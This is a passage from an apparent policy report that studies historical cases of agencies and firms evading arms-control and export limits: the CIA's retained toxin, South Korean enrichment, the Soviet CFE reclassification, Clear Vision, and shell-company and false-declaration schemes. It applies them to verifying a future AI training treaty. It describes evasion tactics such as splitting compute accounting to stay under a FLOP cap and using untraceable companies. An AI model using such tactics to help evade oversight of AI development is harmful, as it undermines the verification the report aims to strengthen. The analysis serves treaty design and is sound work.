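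Gordon and his colleagues had little to gain personally. They knew how much work had gone into the toxin and thought the CIA might need it one day. They also told themselves that the toxin was a chemical and that the order applied to the military, although Schantz thought the order plainly covered it. According to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, thought they were so absorbed in the subject that they could not bear to destroy something that had been hard to make. Staff at an AI laboratory might feel the same about deleting a model that took months to train.

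Helms and Gordon gave conflicting accounts of the order. Helms said that he, Karamessines and Gottlieb had agreed to end the programme and get rid of the material, and that he had given the instruction orally, as he often did. Karamessines said Gottlieb later reported that it was done. Helms did not check, and when Church asked who had told him the toxins were gone, he said he had read it in the newspapers. Gordon swore that he never received an order to destroy the CIA's stock and that he would have obeyed one.

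Both men could be telling the truth if the message stopped with Gottlieb, who should have passed it on. But Colby reported an earlier account from the retired branch chief, evidently Gordon, who said that after the toxin had arrived in Washington, his own superior told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials. He passed on the instruction but did not mention the toxin, which was no longer at Fort Detrick. If that account is right, Gordon did receive an order and carried it out in a way that spared the one item he wanted to keep. There is no sign that Helms wanted the toxin kept, but he was at fault for treating a report that the programme had ended as proof that the toxin was gone.

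The toxin sat in a storeroom about eight feet by ten, where Gordon's staff kept no log and took no inventory. It came to light because Colby repeatedly told employees to report past activities that might now look questionable. In April 1975 an officer outside the project mentioned the link with Fort Detrick. People who remembered the programme believed that the Army had destroyed the CIA's stock, but investigators found no record of the destruction. They searched the CIA's storage rooms and found the toxin on 20 May. The officer who had been responsible for the project in 1970 said he had no idea how it got there.

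### Whether the toxin broke the treaty

Church opened the hearings by saying that the CIA had kept the poisons for five years after the United States made an international commitment not to stockpile them. The dates do not support this, at least if he meant a binding treaty.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 1970 | Nixon renounces toxin weapons |
| Late February 1970 | Gordon accepts the toxin from Fort Detrick |
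| 10 April 1972 | The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature |
| 26 March 1975 | The convention enters into force |
| 20 May 1975 | CIA investigators find the toxin |
| 26 December 1975 | Deadline for getting rid of existing stocks |

*Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives the date the convention entered into force. Before that date, the CIA's chemists were breaking a presidential order and making their country's public promise untrue, but the convention did not yet bind the United States. It had been in force for 55 days at the time of the discovery.

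There is a reasonable case that the United States was in breach of the convention for those 55 days without its leaders' knowledge, although it had not missed the deadline for disposal. In the text reproduced by NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, Article I forbids a state to retain toxins in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article II gives the state up to nine months to destroy its stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes, and requires it to do so "as soon as possible". This implies that merely holding an old stock on the first day was not a breach, but the nine months were for disposal, and nobody was disposing of this toxin. Leonard told the committee that intent was the test, and that keeping a reserve for some other possible use was not legitimate.

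After the discovery, the CIA kept the toxin because Senate leaders had told the agencies under investigation not to destroy anything. The stock eventually went to medical researchers through the National Institutes of Health, according to Molecule of the Month's *Saxitoxin* (1998). Article II allows such a transfer, so the United States complied with the article if the transfer took place by 26 December.

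Leonard did not expect the affair to discourage other countries from arms control. He thought they would believe that the highest levels of the US government had not set out to evade the treaty, though they might ask for stricter checks in future. He recommended clear written orders that reached the people handling the material, and signed certificates sent back up the chain of command. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified their compliance to the president. But a certificate is only as reliable as its signer's knowledge. Helms could have signed one in good faith in 1970, because he believed that Fort Detrick had destroyed everything. Under an AI treaty, a certificate would be useful if it were signed by whoever runs the data centre.

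### Uranium in a South Korean laboratory

South Korea has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. Since 1975, a safeguards agreement has also required it to report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. On 23 August 2004 the government told the IAEA that scientists at the state-run Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium four years earlier and not reported it.

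Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from less than 1% in natural uranium to a few percent for most power reactors and far more for a bomb. The scientists used lasers to separate the isotope from uranium vapour. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the institute produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal, with an average enrichment of 10.2% and a maximum of 77%. A bomb needs kilograms, so the work was sensitive because of the technique rather than the amount produced.

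The experiment was also part of a longer series, with the IAEA counting at least ten related experiments with uranium between 1993 and 2000. The uranium metal came from a batch of about 154 kilograms that South Korea had made in the 1980s and also failed to report.

The inspectors were already pursuing an older case. In the spring of 1982, scientists at the institute's Seoul site had dissolved a small assembly of irradiated uranium to study how to separate the plutonium. A South Korean report dated 31 May that year listed the assembly as still inside the reactor. Another report, in 1983, listed it as discarded and never irradiated. South Korea later put the plutonium in the assembly at 0.7 grams, again far too little for a weapon.

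Seoul said that only the institute's president had authorised the enrichment experiments, that about 14 of its scientists took part, and that the government had known about neither the enrichment nor the plutonium work. Kang, Suzuki and Hayes (2004), in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, written two months before the IAEA's report, put the number at only four or five. They accepted the rest of Seoul's account and wrote that the institute hid the enrichment from the Ministry of Science and Technology, which therefore broke the safeguards agreement unknowingly.

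The institute had a good cover because it was using the same lasers on elements that the IAEA does not monitor, such as gadolinium. The inspectors' limited rights also helped it avoid detection. The IAEA asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and it still said that the laser programme involved no nuclear material.

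In 1997 inspectors took samples at the Seoul site and found two particles containing plutonium. The technique was fairly new and the IAEA was cautious about the result, so it did not raise the matter with South Korea until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. Later samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004, 22 years after it took place.

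The institute confessed to the enrichment before any inspector had found evidence of it. An Additional Protocol had taken effect in South Korea in February 2004, requiring the country to declare more of its nuclear research and giving inspectors more access. The first declaration was due within 180 days. Kang and colleagues explain that the institute expected the new inspections to turn up traces of uranium, so it told the ministry in late June. Under an AI treaty, the prospect of inspection might still prompt a confession, even though a finished training run would probably leave nothing as durable as plutonium particles on a laboratory wall. Inspectors would have to rely more on chip records, stored models and people willing to talk.

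### The doubts about Seoul's account

In the autumn of 2004, Kerr reported in *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* that a diplomat in Vienna close to the IAEA seriously questioned the claim that the scientists had acted alone, because the experiments took place in government facilities. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, a news report on the outcome of the case, gives the diplomat's other reasons: 14 government scientists had taken part, the equipment was expensive, and South Korea had tried to deceive inspectors before.

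South Korea's history also counted against it. President Park Chung-hee started a nuclear weapons programme in 1974 and ended it in late 1976 under American pressure. In 1978 the CIA noted that South Korea had bought laser systems that suggested a limited interest in separating isotopes, though it had no evidence of experiments with uranium. The institute's president did not help either. In September 2004 he told the *Washington Post* that none of the enriched uranium was much above the average level, but the IAEA's report two months later recorded the 77% figure.

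There are also good arguments that the institute acted without the government's knowledge. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of a plan or of high-level support, and pointed out that weapons work would have needed much larger equipment. The government also had a strong reason to avoid such experiments, since it was pressing North Korea to give up its own nuclear programme. The refused visits are weaker evidence of government involvement than they seem. A South Korean embassy official told Kerr that the country had no obligation to allow them before the Additional Protocol took effect. A ministry that believed its institute's denials might have refused for that reason alone, and to the inspectors this would have looked the same as a cover-up.

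The plutonium experiment is harder to explain. By December 1999 the IAEA had given South Korea a specific reason to question its institute, yet Kang and colleagues say that the ministry seems not to have known about the experiment until 2003. South Korean officials said that no records survived and that the scientists involved had died or left the country. That may be true, but four years is a long time to go without an answer. If officials chose not to press the institute, they tolerated a past violation that they had not ordered. The IAEA's report of November 2004 did not settle who had authorised the laser work and left that for further investigation.

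On 26 November 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, expressed "serious concern" but welcomed South Korea's cooperation. It did not refer the case to the UN Security Council, although many had expected it to. The IAEA had reported that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments were continuing. Whether the Board was too lenient depends partly on how much of Seoul's account one believes. The affair also hurt diplomacy. North Korea said it could not discuss its own weapons programme until investigators had fully probed the South's experiments, and talks planned for September 2004 did not take place.

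### What the cases share, and what selection hides

Each of these violators used the money, equipment or secrecy of approved work to go beyond what had been approved, rather than building a secret organisation from nothing. Lohmann had a fund that the navy had deliberately hidden, Gordon had a vault and a project that few people could ask about, and the South Korean scientists had a legitimate laser programme. Under an AI treaty, the closest equivalent would be a laboratory that runs an unauthorised job in its declared or classified data centre. A hidden warehouse of chips would be a weaker parallel because it would have to be built and supplied separately.

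The decisions also rested with very few people: a captain, a branch chief with two colleagues, and, if Seoul is right, the president of an institute. More people took part, but they could assume that someone above them had approval. No foreign intelligence service publicly exposed any of the three cases. Inspectors traced the plutonium through their samples, and the other secrets came out because an insider talked or the violators confessed.

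Lohmann's activities and the South Korean enrichment each stayed hidden for more than four years, and the toxin for five. The training run on 160 H100s described earlier would take 73 days, so violators could finish it even if they stayed hidden for only a tenth as long as the shortest of these cases. Chips are easier to count than grams of toxin, so governments might discover an AI violation sooner, but they would have to discover it much sooner to stop the run.

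These cases are limited evidence because they include only violations that came to light, and those still secret may have lasted longer. There may also be violations that a government discovered within weeks and quietly stopped, which would lower the average duration. All three governments had to answer to an elected parliament, and a newspaper, a Senate committee and international inspectors each played a part. In a closed state, a similar violation might never surface, or outsiders might mistake it for official policy like the Soviet germ weapons programme.

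The small size of most of these violations is another reason for caution in applying them to AI. The American and South Korean cases involved grams and milligrams. Only Lohmann's had real military significance, and his superiors knew more than those in the other two cases. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but large projects plausibly need more money, space and cooperation than a subordinate could obtain without someone senior noticing.

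The cases also do not show how often subordinates break limits. Estimating that would require counting the agencies and laboratories that could have broken limits but complied, and those left no scandal to study. The 3% yearly risk in the earlier calculation therefore remains an assumption.

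## Agencies that interpret a limit in their own favour

An agency can also avoid a limit without disobeying anybody, by deciding for itself what the limit covers. The CIA chemists who kept the shellfish toxin told themselves that Nixon's order applied only to the military. In 1990 the Soviet General Staff openly moved army divisions into the navy so that their weapons would not count under a new treaty. In 1997 the CIA began building a model of a germ bomb, after its lawyers concluded that the ban on biological weapons allowed defensive work.

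In the condition set out earlier, a favourable interpretation mostly lowers s, the chance that a government punishes a violation it has discovered. Leaders will find it hard to dismiss an official who followed the advice of the agency's own lawyers. Staff who would refuse to break a rule outright can also be persuaded to act on a favourable interpretation of it.

### Soviet tanks on the navy's books

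The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two states from NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November. The day before, in Vienna, their delegates had exchanged data on their forces. The Soviet data showed that the General Staff had moved three army divisions to the naval infantry and coastal defence forces. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval units, so the divisions' weapons did not count towards its limits. They made similar claims for vehicles in the nuclear missile forces and civil defence.

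| Holder | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

The total equals about 9% of the tanks, armoured vehicles and guns that the Soviet Union declared in the treaty area. Every weapon that counted was one more to destroy or convert. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, later warned President Gorbachev that giving way would add more than 3,400 items to the 19,700 the country already had to eliminate. He also feared that it would lead to limits on Soviet naval aircraft while the US Navy remained untouched.

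The General Staff's legal case was weak. The counting rules in the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* covered all weapons of the listed types, with exceptions for some vehicles held by internal security forces, for instance, but none for naval infantry. The Soviet claim had some surface plausibility because the negotiators had kept navies off the agenda, at Western insistence. But Yazov told the chief American negotiator, James Woolsey, that if he had been negotiating he would have sought a written exemption for the navy's land-based equipment, in effect conceding that there was none. All 21 other signatories, including the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies, rejected the Soviet reading, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, an official American commentary on the eventual settlement.

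Woolsey flew to Moscow in early December 1990 and met Yazov, who refused to change anything. Yazov said the weapons might come under some future treaty on naval forces, but not under this one. Woolsey replied that the United States would accept that position "over my dead body". On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted corrected data, conceding some smaller items but keeping the naval claim. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, announced the same day that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty* reported that the Soviet side offered in March to count half of the disputed weapons and that the Americans refused.

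American officials disagreed about what the Soviet military wanted. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger*, people at the Pentagon called the military's conduct "plain old chiseling". A State Department expert thought the generals were pressing for talks on navies, but added that they now had to defend the country without the Warsaw Pact as a buffer and wanted to keep whatever they could.

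The dispute had one unusual advantage: nobody had to find the naval weapons, because the Soviet Union had supplied the numbers itself. American estimates about other Soviet data, by contrast, varied widely. Officials first suspected that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing, and intelligence analysts cut this to 2,000 or 3,000 in January 1991. Yet one senator still put the figure at about 18,000 in views printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty.

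### How the two sides settled

By the spring the military was running the Soviet side of the talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Relations Pass 1st Test, Baker, Gorbachev Say* reports that General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, led the Soviet team when Baker came to Moscow in March, although diplomats had led it before. The Foreign Ministry had argued for keeping to the treaty's terms. In May the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, suggested that Gorbachev send Moiseyev to Washington to deal with the problem in person, and Gorbachev agreed.

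Gorbachev's instructions to Moiseyev are less certain. Lunev, in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, writes that Moiseyev had a direct order "not to come home without this problem being resolved", while Yazov had told him that the divisions would disarm only over Yazov's dead body. Lunev had been a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, but he gives no source for either remark, and the second is suspiciously close to what Woolsey had said to Yazov. He also claims that the Soviet military took an American's suggestion to move the divisions to the Interior Ministry, whose forces he says were exempt. But the settlement left the divisions in the navy, and the Soviets had conceded in February that tanks and artillery held by internal security forces did count.

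*Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Popadiuk on the President's Meeting* (Popadiuk, 1991) reports that Moiseyev spent two days in talks with American officials and about 15 minutes with Bush, who repeated the Western position. On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union accepted a set of legally binding obligations alongside the treaty. The navy could keep its divisions, but the Soviet Union had to cut an equal number of weapons elsewhere: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 guns. It could meet 753 of the vehicle cuts by removing the seats along one side and welding in ammunition racks, after which the treaty no longer counted the vehicles as troop carriers. The missile forces kept their 1,701 vehicles, nearly a third of the weapons in dispute, which were capped but not counted in the Soviet total.

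Neither government had to give up its reading of the treaty. The drafters invented the phrase "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying whether the treaty limited the naval weapons. But the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments* explains that, in future, weapons of a limited type would count "regardless of subordination" unless a text specified otherwise.

The treaty had been signed but was not in force during the dispute. It took effect only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the General Staff's manoeuvre never breached a binding limit. The delay also let the other signatories refuse to ratify until they got an answer. Parties to an AI treaty already in force could only threaten to withdraw or retaliate.

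### What the Soviet leaders knew

Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze may have first heard the naval claim in December 1990, at a meeting with Baker in Houston. As Woolsey remembered it, Baker raised the subject, and Shevardnadze let a general answer and sat stone-faced through the tangled explanation. He resigned within a couple of weeks. Some Soviet newspapers linked his resignation to the dispute over the army's weapons, though he had other reasons to go. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that month that the Defence Ministry was acting largely on its own, without the Foreign Ministry's knowledge or agreement.

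That is good evidence of what the Foreign Ministry knew, but poor evidence of what Gorbachev knew. Yazov was himself a minister, so at least some of the leadership knew. The available records do not show whether Gorbachev approved the transfers beforehand. The General Staff said the transfers began in 1987, to protect sea lanes, which would be before the negotiations. Gorbachev had Yazov's written defence of the claim by 4 March 1991 at the latest and did not overrule the claim until May, so he tolerated it for those weeks, whatever he had known earlier.

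A related episode makes it harder to see Gorbachev as a bystander. Before signing, the Soviet military had moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. This was legal, but Western governments suspected that the tanks were a hidden reserve. In December 1990 senior officials reported to Gorbachev that such a reserve was extremely necessary. Two months later, mostly the same officials approved instructions for the new foreign minister to assure Baker that the Soviet Union did not intend to create one. The civilians had adopted the military's policy and were helping to conceal it.

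### A bomb without a fuse

The American case concerns the Biological Weapons Convention. A week before the attacks of 11 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret projects.

The first was Clear Vision, which the CIA began in 1997. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed bombs that release germs in a fine mist. It asked its spies to find or buy one. When they failed, it decided to build a replica and measure how well the design spread its contents. A contractor ran two sets of tests. The replica lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb, and the testers filled it with harmless substitutes for germs.

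At about the same time, Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy, to see how easily a terrorist group or hostile state could do the same. This project too made only harmless substitutes. The third project, to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax that the American vaccine might not protect against, was still only a plan.

Lawyers at the CIA judged Clear Vision lawful because its intent was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it had begun, and some of President Clinton's aides worried that the benefits did not justify the risks. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which found no violation, and the work continued. Officials reconsidered the question after the tests ended in 2000 but could not agree. The CIA closed the project that year but maintained that it had been entitled to run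 it.

The disagreement was about the convention's first article, which contains two bans. The first is on holding germs or toxins without a protective or other peaceful purpose. The second is on developing weapons or equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". A State Department official argued that the second ban has no exception for defence, so even a partial bomb was forbidden. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," another official said. The CIA's defenders could answer that a device built for a laboratory, with no fuse, was not designed for hostile use. Both readings are reasonable, and the convention does not define defensive research, so its text could not settle the disagreement.

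Outside experts also disagreed. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) quotes Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, who called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation" of the convention. James Leonard, the convention's American negotiator, thought the research as reporters described it to him was "foolish, but not illegal".

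### Who had heard about the projects

According to several former senior officials in the Clinton administration, the Pentagon did not report the Nevada factory to the White House, and nobody briefed Clinton on any of the programmes, although he took an intense interest in germ weapons. The CIA's spokesman, Bill Harlow, replied that the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the appropriate committees of Congress on everything it had done. Harlow did not say when the briefings took place, so the White House may still have found out late.

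The Pentagon's reply is harder to reconcile with the officials' account. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), its spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said that all of the work had gone through legal review, consultation between agencies and briefings to Congress. She spoke in detail mostly about the anthrax plan and referred questions about the bomb to the CIA. The former officials, who spoke anonymously, had reason to distance the White House from an embarrassing programme, and Clarke had reason to defend her department. Neither account is backed by documents, so the claim that the White House never heard of the factory remains unconfirmed.

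The anthrax plan was handled better. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which would have run it, asked its lawyers first, and its director wanted more consultation with other agencies before anyone grew the strain. At that stage, reviewers could still have rejected the plan easily. The White House lawyer reviewed Clear Vision when it already had a budget and a contractor and was harder to stop. One former White House official conceded that somebody should have been responsible for checking all the projects against the country's arms control promises, which is a job for the domestic review bodies discussed later.

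Foreign governments barely reacted in public. A European official told Brugger that other countries would now find it easier to pass off suspicious work as biodefence, and that the United States would have been the first to object if it had found another country doing such work. Leonard expected little trouble, because marginal violations seldom become big issues unless some party raises them for unrelated reasons. The attacks a week later may also have reduced criticism.

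A few weeks before the disclosure, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to declare sensitive biodefence sites and open them to inspection. Officials told Miller and colleagues that a significant reason was to keep such projects secret. Clarke said this was "absolutely not" the reason, and that the draft would have made defensive work very difficult. If the officials were right, an agency's interpretation of a limit had begun to affect which agreements its government would sign.

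### Training runs called defensive

Nobody has yet had to interpret an AI treaty, so the following examples are invented. Suppose an intelligence agency hears that a rival has trained a model that can break into power grids. The agency fails to steal a copy, so it trains its own to learn how to defend against the original. Its lawyers advise that the treaty bans developing frontier AI but not researching threats. The case resembles Clear Vision, but that project's replica bomblet lacked a fuse, and the agency has no equivalent part to leave out of its model. A model trained to reproduce a dangerous ability has that ability, and staff can copy it in minutes.

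An agency might also justify exceeding a limit on further training by calling the training a test. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do often train it further on the dangerous task, because it may not show its full ability otherwise. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits further training and makes no exception for this practice.

An agency might also argue that some of its computation does not count towards the limit. Suppose a laboratory uses 7 × 10^23 FLOP to adjust a new model's parameters and another 5 × 10^23 to run older models that write the new model's training examples. The total of 1.2 × 10^24 is above the draft's limit of 10^24, but the laboratory is below the limit if it counts only the first figure. A treaty could require in one sentence that both be counted, but only if its drafters thought of it, and engineers will keep inventing methods that the drafters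 did not foresee.

This problem is worse when the work is classified. The Soviet claim appeared in data that 21 other governments could read, and they objected within weeks. A secret reinterpretation can last until someone discloses it, and the agency's lawyers may be the only people who ever test the argument.

### National security exclusions in today's AI law

Two existing legal texts exclude much of this work. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, does not apply to systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Any kind of organisation can rely on this exclusion, including a private contractor. The word "exclusively" limits it, however. According to the preamble, if an intelligence service lends a system to the ordinary police, even temporarily, the Act covers that use.

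The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in the same year. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence entirely. It also lets governments exempt activities "related to" protecting their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. "Related to" is much looser than "exclusively". It can describe the work of a civilian laboratory that trains a general-purpose model and shows it to the defence ministry.

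Neither text caps training, and governments wrote the exclusions openly, so an agency that uses them is not violating anything. The exclusions would become a problem if negotiators copied them into a treaty that does set limits. Negotiators might well want to, because officials are used to the language and defence ministries will ask for it.

### Wording that leaves the decision to the agency

The wording of a limit determines what an outsider must know to contradict the agency. An outsider can dispute a quantity by counting, but can't dispute a purpose without knowing what the agency intended.

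| Rule | Who decides in practice | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Protective purposes are allowed | The agency, which knows its own purpose best | Biological Weapons Convention, on germs and toxins |
| Activities related to national security are exempt | The agency, with few grounds for anyone to object | Council of Europe convention |
| Exclusively military or security uses are exempt | The agency at first, but outsiders can point to a second use | EU AI Act |
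| Every item of a given type counts, whoever holds it | Anyone who can count the items | The 1991 settlement on conventional forces |
| The activity needs joint approval beforehand | The other parties' inspectors | Scher and colleagues' rule for medium-sized training runs |

Clear wording does not stop an agency from trying to interpret a limit in its own favour. The conventional forces treaty counted all weapons of the listed types, yet the Soviet General Staff claimed an exception that the text did not contain. Because the wording was clear, nobody else supported the Soviet claim, whereas the looser wording of the biological convention divided American officials. The comparison is not a clean test, because the conventional forces treaty also had a data exchange and was still unratified, which left room to bargain, while the biological convention had no inspections.

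An AI treaty could adopt the rule that came out of the Soviet dispute and count chips no matter which ministry, company or service holds them. It could also require governments to report when they move a cluster from one body to another. The conventional forces treaty already required this for many weapons that went to internal security forces.

Exceptions for defence are harder to write, because some defensive work is worth doing. A government that may never train a dangerous model will know less about what a violator could build. If foreign inspectors had to approve the work first, they would learn which threats a country was studying, and so where it thought itself weak. This was much of the American objection to biological inspections in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead lets a state keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical or protective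 purposes, and requires it to open the plant that makes them to inspection.

By analogy, each party to an AI treaty could have a yearly FLOP allowance for defensive training, usable only in a declared data centre. The agency would still choose its own experiments, but lawyers could not enlarge the allowance by describing the experiments differently. The allowance would have to shrink as training methods improved.

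## How firms have evaded treaties and export controls

Unlike a state agency, which can argue about what a limit means, a company that wants to exceed one usually has to hide what it is doing, because the government that accepted the limit can fine it or close it down. Some firms have hidden violations for years. In the early 1980s a Japanese toolmaker and a Norwegian arms company sold restricted machinery to the Soviet Union. From about 2007 factories, apparently many of them in eastern China, secretly made large amounts of a chemical that almost every government had agreed to phase out.

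### Profits and false papers

A ban gives firms that cheat an advantage over rivals that comply. It also makes the product scarce, so anyone who can still supply it can charge more.

A trader called Taifun profited from the scarcity of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, by importing them from China into the European Union (EU). The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that does undercover work, reports that one of these gases, CFC-12, cost $2 per kilogram in China and sold for $35 in the EU as "recycled" material. Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs over three years. If all of that had been CFC-12, the price difference would have totalled about $21 million.

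Taifun told its customers that the chemicals came from old German military stocks. Everyone might have accepted the paperwork if a buyer in Belgium had not become suspicious of Chinese markings on the cylinders. Tests found none of the impurities that recycled material would contain.

Governments that control exports rely heavily on exporters' written declarations of what they are selling, who will use it and for what purpose. Officials use these declarations to decide whether to grant a licence. An exporter may lie about the product or name a false end user, a customer who will pass the goods on to somebody else. If the goods go through several intermediaries, each may describe its own purchase truthfully without knowing where they will end up, so the exporter's government knows much more about the first sale than the last.

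### Anonymous companies for sale

AI chip smugglers already use shell companies, which have no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. A customer can set one up online within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. If nobody checks the customer's identity, the police may never be able to trace the company to its owner.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires firms that sell companies to identify the real owners. In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms do so. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails requesting a confidential company to nearly 3,800 firms in about 180 countries. They randomly varied the customer's apparent nationality and some of the wording so they could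 compare the replies with those to an ordinary, low-risk customer.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. The table gives some of the results outside the United States, leaving out firms that refused or that accepted an uncertified copy of an identity document.

| What the email contained | Emails sent | Offered a company without identification | Asked for certified identification | Did not reply |
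|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer, no added wording | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| A mention of the FATF rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| A mention of legal penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| An offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| A customer from a corrupt country, working in government procurement | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| A customer with apparent links to terrorism | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

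Reminding firms of the international rule made no significant difference. In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman report that offering to pay extra reduced compliance, but their figures are not clear evidence that the firms could be bribed. Fewer firms asked for certified identification when offered more money, but fewer offered an untraceable company too. Apparent links to terrorism had their largest effect on whether firms replied at all.

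American firms responded more to the mention of a domestic enforcer than of an international body. When the email said that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, enforced disclosure rules, the share of firms offering a company without requiring identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Mentioning the FATF lowered it only to 9.8%. Firms may give little weight to an international rule until an authority they already deal with enforces it.

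The worst results came from rich countries, including some that had promoted the standard. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a customer would have to approach about 10 providers in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, to get an untraceable company, but more than 25 in offshore financial centres. Most American providers ignored the emails, but over 40% of those that replied offered a company without asking for identification.

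Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020–21, after many governments had tightened their rules. Their approaches produced an untraceable company 10% of the time, compared with 8.7% a decade earlier. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the small increase may not reflect a real change, but there was no sign of improvement. Several governments had meanwhile set up public registers of company owners without checking the entries, and the British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

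These results measure only offers, since the researchers did not buy the companies. They also measure compliance with an international standard that some governments had never fully turned into law, and many countries did not regulate these providers at all. Some of the firms were therefore breaking no domestic rule, and their non-compliance reflects poor national implementation more than corporate dishonesty.

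A violator can also keep looking until it finds a willing provider. If each email has an independent 8.7% chance of getting an offer, 25 emails give a 90% chance of at least one. Under an AI treaty, a regulator that counted chips by owner might mistake one large customer for ten small, unrelated ones. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids part of this problem by limiting the size of a cluster, whoever owns it, but inspectors would still need to find the cluster.

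### Milling machines for Soviet shipyards

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no inspectors or penalties of its own. Each member enforced the lists through its domestic law.

Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, agreed in 1981 to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could cut metal along nine axes at once, which made them suitable for shaping ship propellers precisely. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computerised controls.

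CoCom's rules barred the sale, but Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controls were for equipment the rules allowed. Both governments approved the exports. The machines arrived in 1982 and 1983, and Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union several less advanced ones in 1984.

In late 1985 Hitori Kumagai, who had worked on the deal for a Japanese trading company, described it in a letter to CoCom. The Japanese ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. American officials kept pressing the matter, but the Japanese authorities acted against the company only in 1987, when a Norwegian police investigation supported Kumagai's account.

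Norway owned Kongsberg but still had no clear view of what the company was selling. Japan's failure is harder to excuse. Its officials may have approved the original papers in good faith, but by 1986 an insider had given them a specific accusation, and they let the accused company settle the matter. If they preferred not to know, the ministry, at least, came close to tolerating the sales.

The penalties in Japan were small. The government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen (about $16,000), roughly a thousandth of the value of the original deal, and gave two employees suspended prison sentences. The case concerned later exports because the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the nine-axis machines had passed.

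The United States punished the firms much more heavily, although the sales had not broken any treaty with it. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. For three years, a 1988 law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and barred both parent companies from most US government contracts. The risk of losing foreign customers may still deter a firm that has little to fear from its own government.

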